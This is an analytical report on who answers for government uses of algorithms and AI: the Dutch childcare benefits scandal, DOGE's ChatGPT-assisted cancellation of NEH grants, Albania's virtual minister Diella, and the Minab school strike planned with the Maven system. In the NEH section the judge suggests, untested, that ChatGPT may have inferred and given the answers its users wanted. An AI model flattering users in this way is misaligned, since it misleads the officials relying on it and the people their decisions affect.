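The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data, including in the risk model. It later fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a blacklist of people suspected of fraud. Nextens, a publisher for tax professionals, pointed out that one part of the government was in effect fining another. The decisions officially found that the tax authority had broken the law, but they did not penalise any individual.

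In May 2020 two of the government's own state secretaries filed a criminal complaint about suspected discrimination and *knevelarij*, the crime in which an official demands money he or she knows is not owed. Prosecutors announced on 7 January 2021, eight days before the cabinet resigned, that they would not investigate.

The prosecutors' main reason was that they saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime. Officials who sent out repayment demands had applied the law as the Council of State then understood it, so prosecutors could not say that those officials knew the money was not owed. The Council later abandoned that reading of the law. On discrimination, prosecutors accepted that foreign parents had faced more checks. But they found no sign that officials had then judged these parents' entitlement more strictly, and they did not consider extra checks alone to meet the criminal definition of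 discrimination. Parents could still complain of discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which opened its own investigation after receiving several dozen complaints, according to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies.

Prosecutors added that the officials would in principle have been immune anyway. The Dutch Supreme Court recognised the state's immunity from criminal prosecution in 1994, in a case about fuel pollution at the Volkel air base, reasoning that ministers answer to parliament for what the state does. Later judgments extended it to officials who carry out a public task and believe they are serving the public interest. It does not cover officials who act for personal gain, but prosecutors found no evidence that these officials had. In 2015 the Dutch Senate rejected a bill to abolish the immunity of public bodies, partly because opponents thought that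 prosecuting the state was incompatible with parliamentary control.

An appeal court later reviewed the decision not to prosecute. According to the tax news site Taxence, the judges found that the tax authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law but did not think this justified departing from settled case law on immunity.

Victims also tried to have politicians prosecuted. Nextens reports that twenty of them filed a complaint against five current and former ministers. According to *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2021), a letter to parliament, a complaint on behalf of 87 victims also named Rutte. Ministers stand trial before the Supreme Court for crimes in office, but only the government or the lower house can order the prosecution, and neither did.

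The justification for immunity is that parliament will hold ministers to account instead. Accountability then depends heavily on the political sanction, which in this case was the cabinet's resignation two months before an election that the prime minister won.

### Compensation in 2026

More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. The official recovery organisation had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, and it paid at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The average payment was €40,400. Some applicants did not qualify, so fewer than 69,000 families were officially recognised.

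Parents with larger losses can claim more, but these claims are being processed slowly. The government's latest progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), describes one route for them as well under way. But according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, a foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month in September and would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget at nearly €12 billion and reports that thousands of objections are still undecided. After press reports suggested that some parents had received too much, the government responded in July in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de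 staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

Money cannot repair some of the harm. Since 2005 the courts have placed more than 3,500 children in care after wrongful accusations and demands for repayment had put their parents in financial distress. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* estimates that only about 5% have returned home. A state commission is examining the removals in general but will not, for now, reassess individual files, so these families still lack an explanation of what happened to them.

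### What the resignation achieved

The political system can reasonably claim to have corrected itself. Journalists and members of parliament uncovered what officials had not disclosed, the cabinet accepted collective blame, and the state committed billions of euros to the victims. But because the blame was collective, parliament did not have to work out the share of each minister who had overseen the tax authority. The choice of Sandra Palmen, the state secretary who now runs the recovery operation, also suggests some learning. As a legal adviser at Toeslagen, she warned in a 2017 memo that the service had wronged the CAF 11 parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

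Most of the important corrections came before the resignation. Toeslagen dropped the nationality indicator in 2018, the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, and parliament passed a law in 2020 allowing relief for hardship. The €30,000 offer followed in December 2020. Fear of losing office may well have hastened that offer, so the threat of a political sanction probably did more to bring about corrections than the sanction itself. Later measures included a statute on the recovery operation and a public register of government algorithms, which opened in December 2022.

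The resignation did not directly affect the people who built the model or relied on it, because they did not hold political office. Prosecutors treated officials' actions as collective conduct and saw no reason to examine individual files. The resignation also did not settle whether the tax authority's other selection tools were lawful. In August 2025 the data protection authority was still asking for a plan to test them, including against the European rule that restricts fully automated decisions, according to an internal note in Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

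## US humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT by officials who lacked the power

In early April 2025, two men working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up that January, cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. One of the men had used ChatGPT, a chatbot, to find reasons for ending many of the grants. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds, one of which was that DOGE had no power over the grants.

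Unlike the Dutch prosecutors, the grantees' lawyers looked closely at individual officials. They questioned under oath the people who had used ChatGPT and obtained the question those people had typed into it.

### Who may end a grant

Congress created the NEH in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes in the humanities. The power to award grants belongs to its Chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The Chair acts with the advice of the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the Chair and 26 private citizens. The Chair generally may not approve or reject an application before receiving the council's recommendation. Adam Wolfson, the current acting chair, testified that peer reviewers usually assess a proposal, staff make a recommendation, the council reviews it and the Chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's recommendations more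 than 90% of the time.

The statute also lets the council authorize the Chair to decide alone on applications for $30,000 or less, but the council must review those decisions, and the law caps the total sum. McMahon found no provision that gave DOGE any part in the process.

The law is less detailed on ending grants than on awarding them. If a recipient substantially fails to do what the money was for, the Chair may count this against the recipient's future applications, forbid the use of the NEH's name or require a disclaimer. A federal regulation lets the agency terminate an award for breach of its terms or, "to the extent authorized by law", because the award no longer serves the agency's priorities. McMahon conceded that the rules on the Chair and the council concern awarding grants rather than ending them. But the powers that apply after an award also belong to the Chair or the agency.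 Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations in his roughly two decades at the NEH, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

### From a spreadsheet to a termination list

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". In February he ordered each agency head to review grants "in consultation with" a DOGE team lead. Formally, then, the agency head made the decisions with advice from DOGE. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects.

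Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, both in their twenties, first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or administered grants. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under headings including "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, Wolfson sent them the staff's spreadsheet.

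Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He also did not supply the grant applications or the experts' reviews, which neither he nor Cavanaugh had read.

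Because Fox had asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, even a slight connection was enough for a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a whaling museum that had promised an "inclusive" exhibition. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what answers its users wanted and given them. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did answer no for some projects, so the "at all" wording and the lack of a definition of DEI may explain the yes answers just as much.

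Fox copied the explanations word for word into spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. The resulting lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from President Biden's term survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had cancelled solely because it had identified them as related to DEI.

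### What the agency's head did

Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, shared some of DOGE's aims. He testified that he understood the goal to be a "clean slate" after the Biden years. But he did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was getting "pressure from the top" and that "we'd prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

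DOGE drafted the termination notices, and Fox sent them from an address outside the NEH's system. The notices ended with McDonald's typed signature. He had allowed DOGE to use his name but had not typed it himself.

One version of the notice told grantees that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked whether it complied. The notice did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT, so recipients had good reason to think that the agency's head had made the decision. A reference entry, MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, still says that McDonald cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates. Inside the agency, the director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision".

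### Free speech, equal protection and lack of power

McMahon's first ground was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. McMahon held that NEH grants fund the grantees' own speech, because the agency disclaims their opinions and does not control what they write. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may decline to pay for an activity, but the government may not withdraw funding for grantees' speech because it dislikes the views expressed. DOGE had done this by singling out projects it associated with DEI, and had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

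The government cited cases in which the Supreme Court had upheld limits on public funding. McMahon replied that in those cases the limits came from Congress. Congress had instead expressly authorised the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities.

The second ground was equal protection. The government needs an exceptionally strong justification for treating people differently by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, and a strong one for doing so by sex. ChatGPT had answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss literature about war. Fox defended labelling as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, by saying it was "focused on a singular race". McMahon held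 that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, because a project's connection with a particular group has no bearing on whether it is wasteful or lacks merit.

The third ground was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*. Courts allow this type of claim only if the claimant shows that no statute rules out judicial review, that no other procedure is available, and that the officials plainly exceeded their powers. McMahon found that DOGE had no power at all over these grants, whereas most disputes about official power concern how far it extends. In a separate dispute over public access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory and that Congress had not created it. That position supported the government's argument that DOGE was exempt from disclosure, but it seriously weakened the government's defence once it emerged that DOGE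 had been making decisions. A presidential order could not give DOGE that power, and Trump's orders had in any case left the decisions to agency heads.

This ground does not depend on AI. If Fox and Cavanaugh had spent a year reading every application with a panel of historians, they would still have been making decisions that the law assigned to somebody else. If McDonald had instead put the same question to ChatGPT himself and freely chosen to cancel the same grants, the objection to DOGE's role would have disappeared. But ChatGPT's answers would have been no better, and the constitutional objections would have remained, as would the question of whether a Chair may cancel grants wholesale for such reasons.

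Grantees have also won where AI does not appear to have been an issue. In *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*, which does not mention AI, Larson reports that Judge Indira Talwani ruled for a group of states in a dispute over billions of dollars in federal grants. She held that the administration could not apply new priorities to awards that had already been made.

McMahon did not decide the legal question that bears most directly on AI, which is whether an agency with the necessary power may lawfully rely on one-line answers from a chatbot. The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not rule on this claim because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on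 her jurisdiction over it. National Law Review's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall* (2026) interprets her scathing criticism of the process as treating the use of generative AI as evidence of arbitrary action, but she did not rule on whether the cancellations were arbitrary.

### The attempt to blame ChatGPT

The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications, and that Fox had used its answers only for context. McMahon rejected this. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and decided that a connection with DEI would count against a grant. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale, and Fox defended several of the rationales under oath. SDNY Blog highlights McMahon's comparison of the government's argument to the excuse used by one of the comedian Flip Wilson's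 characters, that the devil had made her do it. McMahon also pointed out that courts sanction lawyers who submit cases invented by a chatbot, even though those lawyers could offer the same excuse.

Under her ruling, a program's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them as part of an official action. This leaves little room for the defence, because an official who uses a program's answer has either checked it and agreed, and so made the judgement himself, or chosen to rely on it unchecked.

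However, the rule makes the government responsible as an institution and does not by itself identify the person who should be held accountable. Identifying that person was easy here because Fox both wrote the question and compiled the list. A court could use the same reasoning to hold the Dutch state responsible for its risk model's scores, but it would have much more trouble establishing who chose the criteria.

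### Why the grantees could prove their case

When McMahon first considered the *ultra vires* argument in 2025, she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked the power to cancel the grants. She temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds instead. At that point she had no detailed information about DOGE's role or its use of ChatGPT.

The government then produced 27 documents as the official record of the decision. None of them explained how the grants were chosen, and none came from DOGE. In December 2025 McMahon ruled the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs also took depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. According to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs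 used both the depositions and the records when they asked for judgment in March 2026.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) argues that the bluntness of the exchanges with ChatGPT made the discriminatory motive clear, and that such direct evidence is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials seldom leave a written record that they are cancelling a project because it concerns Black history, but hundreds of spreadsheet entries in this case came close to being one.

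Other officials may learn to word their prompts more carefully. One who asked a chatbot whether each project matched "the agency's priorities" would leave much weaker evidence of discrimination, but would still need the legal power to cancel the grants. The evidence in this case survived partly because Fox happened to keep ChatGPT's answers in his spreadsheets. The plaintiffs complained that he, Cavanaugh and McDonald had failed to preserve messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

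The grantees were also well placed to sue, because each had lost a specific award. The writer Elizabeth Kadetsky had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft, and says that the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university job. Such a financial loss gives a person standing, the right to bring a claim in court. The plaintiffs also claimed more broadly that the government was dismantling the NEH by closing programmes and cutting staff. McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025, partly for lack of standing. A historian who might have won a grant next year from a closed programme would find their loss much harder to prove.

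Because the statute named the Chair, the court could also ask whether McDonald had really decided. He testified that he "was the final decider". A judge may decide a case without a trial only if no important fact is genuinely in dispute, and sworn testimony can often create such a dispute. McMahon gave his claim no weight because his own email contradicted it and he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. Her conclusion seems right on this evidence. But if McDonald had written a more guarded email, the government would have had a better chance of forcing a trial.

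### Payment, penalties and appeal

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the successful plaintiffs, reports that she also ordered it to rescind the notices and extended the ruling to the whole class of about 1,400 grantees. She did not order immediate payment. Contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, so grantees may have to sue again there to get their money.

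For some grant recipients, the ruling came after their grants were due to end. The historian Benjamin Holtzman, who says that the terms of his grant barred him from teaching, was due to finish in August 2025. On 24 July 2026, it was still unclear when the money would be distributed, according to *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026). Nearly a third of the new funding was for projects celebrating the country's 250th anniversary. McMahon had accepted that an administration may set its own priorities for future awards, within the limits of the statute and the Constitution. The administration has also proposed eliminating the NEH in its 2027 budget.

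The judgment did not penalise anyone personally. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, which avoided the question of whether officials are immune from personal damages. The plaintiffs also sought sanctions over the missing Signal messages, but McMahon refused because they had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that anyone meant to hide evidence. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) notes that McDonald has been nominated as the NEH's permanent chair.

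Veltman's July report does not mention a government appeal against the judgment, but there may have been one. The American Council of Learned Societies and its fellow plaintiffs have themselves appealed over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and a federal appeals court was due to hear that appeal on 29 May.

If the government appeals, it will probably argue that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 gave this argument some support. McMahon found that they did not apply because her ruling rested on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of power, and did not order the government to pay. According to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, government lawyers have since made jurisdiction their main argument in a dispute over Harvard's research grants. If that argument succeeded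 in the NEH case, grantees would have to go to a court that can award money but, as McMahon pointed out, cannot hear their free speech and equal protection claims.

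## Albania's AI minister and the limits of ministerial responsibility

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government and take charge of public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court. In October 2026 the court declared that a machine cannot take over public powers, but it dismissed the challenge on jurisdictional grounds without deciding whether the arrangement was constitutional.

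The Australian and Dutch authorities had disclosed too little about what their software did, whereas Rama announced a far larger role for Diella than it appears to have.

### The announcement and the decrees

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Some 36,000 documents carried its digital seal by then.

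On 11 September Rama presented Diella to his Socialist Party as a member of the next government. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reports that he promised that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, which would become "100-percent corruption-free".

The legal documents were more cautiously worded. The next day President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree. According to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), the decree also made Rama responsible for "the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. A second decree, on 15 September, repeated this provision and appointed 16 ministers. Diella was not one of them, as Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* pointed out.

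When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports that his office said the decree gave the prime minister "a specific function". But the government's website describes Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

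On 18 September Rama used some of his speaking time in parliament to show a video message from Diella. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him explaining that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. The script had the avatar call itself "constitutional", and opposition members walked out.

### What Diella does in tenders

A month after the announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had not disclosed Diella's training data, its code or how people supervised it.

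Rama has described a narrower role. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only rapid data processing to Diella, not final decisions. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told the newspaper that Diella is meant to detect irregularities among bidders and determine whether they meet the conditions for taking part. He thought it was too early to assess the results.

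A program that awarded contracts would presumably need a statutory basis, like the British and Australian provisions that let computers make benefit decisions, whereas one that checks documents only supports the official who makes the award. But if that official, without checking the program's findings, excludes every company it marks as ineligible, that is authority drift, whatever the program's title.

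Later government statements suggest that much of this is still a plan. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated statement that was online by September 2026, the economy minister described bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. By mid-November 2026 Rama had presented a new system of centralised purchasing. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* says that technology will support every stage while people continue to make the decisions. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella, who still had the title of minister, introduced the system in a video.

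### The opposition's challenge and the government's reply

The 39 members, all from the Democratic Party, asked the court to strike out the passages about Diella in both decrees. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports their argument that only parliament can create a body of ministerial rank, so the president had exceeded his powers. They also argued that Diella could not meet the constitutional conditions for ministers. DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility.

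These objections are independent. Diella could not have led a ministry of AI even if parliament had created one by statute, and the missing statute would still have been a problem if the president had created the ministry by decree and appointed a human to run it.

Outside the court, the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Rama answered publicly that Diella would not make final decisions. Together with the explanation from the president's office, this amounted to saying that Diella was not legally a minister. The reply is hard to reconcile with the promise that Diella would decide every tender, but it was a fairly strong legal defence.

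### The ruling of 8 October 2026

Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement. The judges called the question new and began with the principle that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that using AI cannot change who is responsible and accountable for exercising them.

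The court then considered three possible grounds for hearing the case and rejected each of them:

- It can review general rules made by public bodies. The passages in the decrees concerned only Rama and set no general rule.
- It can settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers. The 39 members could not bring such a dispute, because they were not a party to one and it did not directly affect any power of their own.
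- It can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office and was properly appointed to it. Diella did not hold such an office, whatever the decrees called it.

The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. It described Diella, the virtual minister, as a computer program without legal capacity, to which the rules on eligibility for office do not apply, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court also found that Diella lacked the features of a ministry, such as an organisational structure, property and legal liability.

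The opposition wanted the court to find that Diella could not be a minister. The court came close, but because it found that Diella held no office, there was no appointment to review. The same problem arises in Australian law when a court finds that nobody made a decision, because there is then no decision to review.

Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the passages down. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports their view that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. In practice, a company that believes a virtual minister rejected its bid may not know which official to challenge. The American grantees had a similar problem, since their notices bore the name of a man who had not made the decision.

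### A principle without a remedy

The reasons also contain guidance on how public bodies should use AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the requirements, including a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against discrimination and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. The body or official to whom the law gave the power always remains responsible and cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility.

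As a statement of law, this rules out authority drift. But because the court dismissed the request, it did not order the government to adopt a legal framework, explain how Diella works or stop calling it a minister. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes that the decrees remain in force, and ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* adds that the court did not confirm that they are constitutional.

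Somebody else will therefore have to bring a case in which the principle affects the outcome. The claimant is likely to be a company that lost a tender. If a program marked its bid as ineligible and an official awarded the contract to a rival, the company could argue that the law required the official to make the decision and that she merely accepted the program's result. It would then have to prove that she never considered the bid. The American grantees proved something similar with internal documents and sworn testimony. Without access to similar evidence, the Albanian company could do little to rebut an official who said that she had checked.

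The ruling may also make a second constitutional challenge harder. One judge agreed that the request should be dismissed, but thought the court should have stopped after finding that the decrees set no general rule. He warned that the majority, by addressing grounds the opposition had not raised, might prevent others from relying on those grounds later, since courts generally refuse to reopen questions they have already decided.

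A separate lawsuit avoids the problem of standing because the plaintiff has a personal stake, which the members of parliament lacked. Anila Bisha, the actor who supplied Diella's face and voice, says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company and the agency that built Diella, and wants the court to suspend the virtual minister until it has ruled. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit meaningless. Bisha's claim concerns her image and not public power, so if she won, the government might only need to give Diella a different face.

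### Ministerial responsibility for a machine

The decrees make Rama answerable to parliament for Diella, a clearer arrangement than in Robodebt, where two departments shared responsibility. But responsibility for a program's "functioning" is different from responsibility for each contract awarded with its help. Under the court's principle, the official or body with legal power over the tender must answer for the award. If a program wrongly excluded a bidder, that official could blame a faulty system, and Rama could say the official should have checked it.

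Rama might also say, as Scott Morrison did about Robodebt, that he had relied on expert advisers. A prime minister cannot realistically inspect the settings of a procurement program, but Parliament could reasonably expect him to explain who controlled those settings, who audited them and what happened when someone reported an error.

Political sanctions are also difficult to apply. A prime minister can dismiss a human minister over a corrupt tender, and the minister loses an office they presumably wanted to keep. Switching Diella off would punish nobody. Parliament could try to remove Rama, but a majority that supports him is unlikely to do so over one contract. Even a whole cabinet can resign and lose little, as the Dutch case showed.

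The case of Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, shows how a human minister can be held accountable. Prosecutors accused her of violating equal treatment in public tenders, and a special anti-corruption court suspended her from office in November 2025. The Constitutional Court lifted the suspension in December, but it came back into force on 6 February 2026 when the court split four to four on the government's challenge, according to NOA's *Zbardhet arsyetimi i Gjykatës Kushtetuese* (2026). The court stressed that ministers can be held legally responsible for breaking the law.

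El País reported that Rama was refusing to let parliament lift Balluku's immunity, so holding her accountable was not straightforward. But she was at least a person whom a court could suspend and prosecutors could seek to put on trial.

### The criminal case against the heads of the agency that built Diella

Albania's National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built Diella and runs the state's digital infrastructure. El País reports that the special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest on suspicion of rigging its tenders.

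Prosecutors suspect the two women of favouring a criminal group that had gained privileged access to the agency's contracts, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The prosecutors allege that the bribes included wine boxes filled with cash. In August 2025 men in a vehicle with a police siren seized Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Prosecutors suspect the same criminal group organised the abduction.

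By early September 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The investigation was continuing, and no court had convicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and the reported allegations do not include tampering with Diella.

The case still bears on Rama's main argument for Diella. He calls Albania "a country of cousins" and says that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. This is reasonable, because an official whose cousin is bidding faces a temptation that a program does not. However, the program's operators can face the same temptation, and they can influence the result without any visible favouritism in the program.

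Suppose two companies bid to supply computers to schools. One has six years' experience and asks for €900,000. The other has twelve years' and asks for €1 million. If the program requires at least five years' experience, both qualify and the cheaper bid may win. If an operator raises the minimum to ten years, the program excludes the cheaper company before anyone compares prices. The program applies the same rule to both companies, but the operator has chosen the winner. An operator could get the same result by deleting a past contract from the cheaper company's record.

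Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation, told the OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check its results. Rama joked at a conference in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". In practice, whoever can change Diella's rules and data has more control over the system than the minister who answers for it in parliament.

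The arrests partly answer the opposition's question about whom the police would arrest, since prosecutors can still pursue the people who run an agency after it builds an AI system. But the alleged tender-rigging left familiar kinds of evidence, including cash and a man willing to describe his abduction. If someone rigged a tender by changing a threshold in the program, the only evidence might be a log entry, and the agency under investigation might keep the log. An independent auditor would need a separate record of the program's rules and data, and of everyone who had changed them.

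## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab during lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US military's main intelligence database still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for years. Planners had used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program with AI functions, to help prepare their targets.

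Unlike the DOGE staff who cancelled humanities grants without the power to do so, military commanders have the power to approve targets. Whether the president could fight this war without authorisation from Congress is a separate dispute. The difficulty at Minab is that many people helped check the target, and some apparently relied on a check that nobody had made.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot yet check accounts of it against the documents. The fullest account, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with anonymous officials. Some of them took part in the inquiry but said there were limits on what they could share, so the account is incomplete.

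Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count by the investigative outlet Drop Site News of at least 156, of whom 120 were children and 26 were teachers. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, according to Military Times, while Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175. Some of the confusion arises because some reports use 168 for everyone who died and others use it for the children alone.

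### From an intelligence record to a missile

The military calls the sequence of steps leading to an attack the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts identify a place and record what it is. Imagery specialists examine pictures of it, and specialists called targeteers work out how to strike it and with which weapon. Lawyers advise on whether the attack is lawful. A commander then approves the strike and a crew launches the weapon.

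A commander can delegate the power to approve targets. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration allowed lower-level officers to authorise lethal force. The Pentagon has not named the person who approved the Minab target.

Planners use Maven to assemble and compare possible targets, a step that comes between the intelligence records and the later reviews. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping within a single program. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours drawing up a list of proposed targets and checking how each would serve the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

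Most of the later steps depend on the original record. If a record describes a school as a naval barracks, a targeteer can choose a suitable missile, a lawyer can correctly advise that a barracks is a lawful target, and a commander can reasonably conclude that destroying it will weaken the enemy's navy. All three can do their jobs competently and still kill children. To find the mistake, somebody has to check the evidence for the description, for instance by looking at a recent satellite picture.

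### The outdated record

The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building had also been removed, three public entrances opened, and the walls painted blue and pink. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media.

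In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, from which planners draw their targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that officials reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, then passed the building to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code labelling it a military target.

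The analyst had acted as a careful official should, but the organisation had not provided a way for the note to reach the people choosing targets. The two Australian departments behind Robodebt similarly failed to share legal advice.

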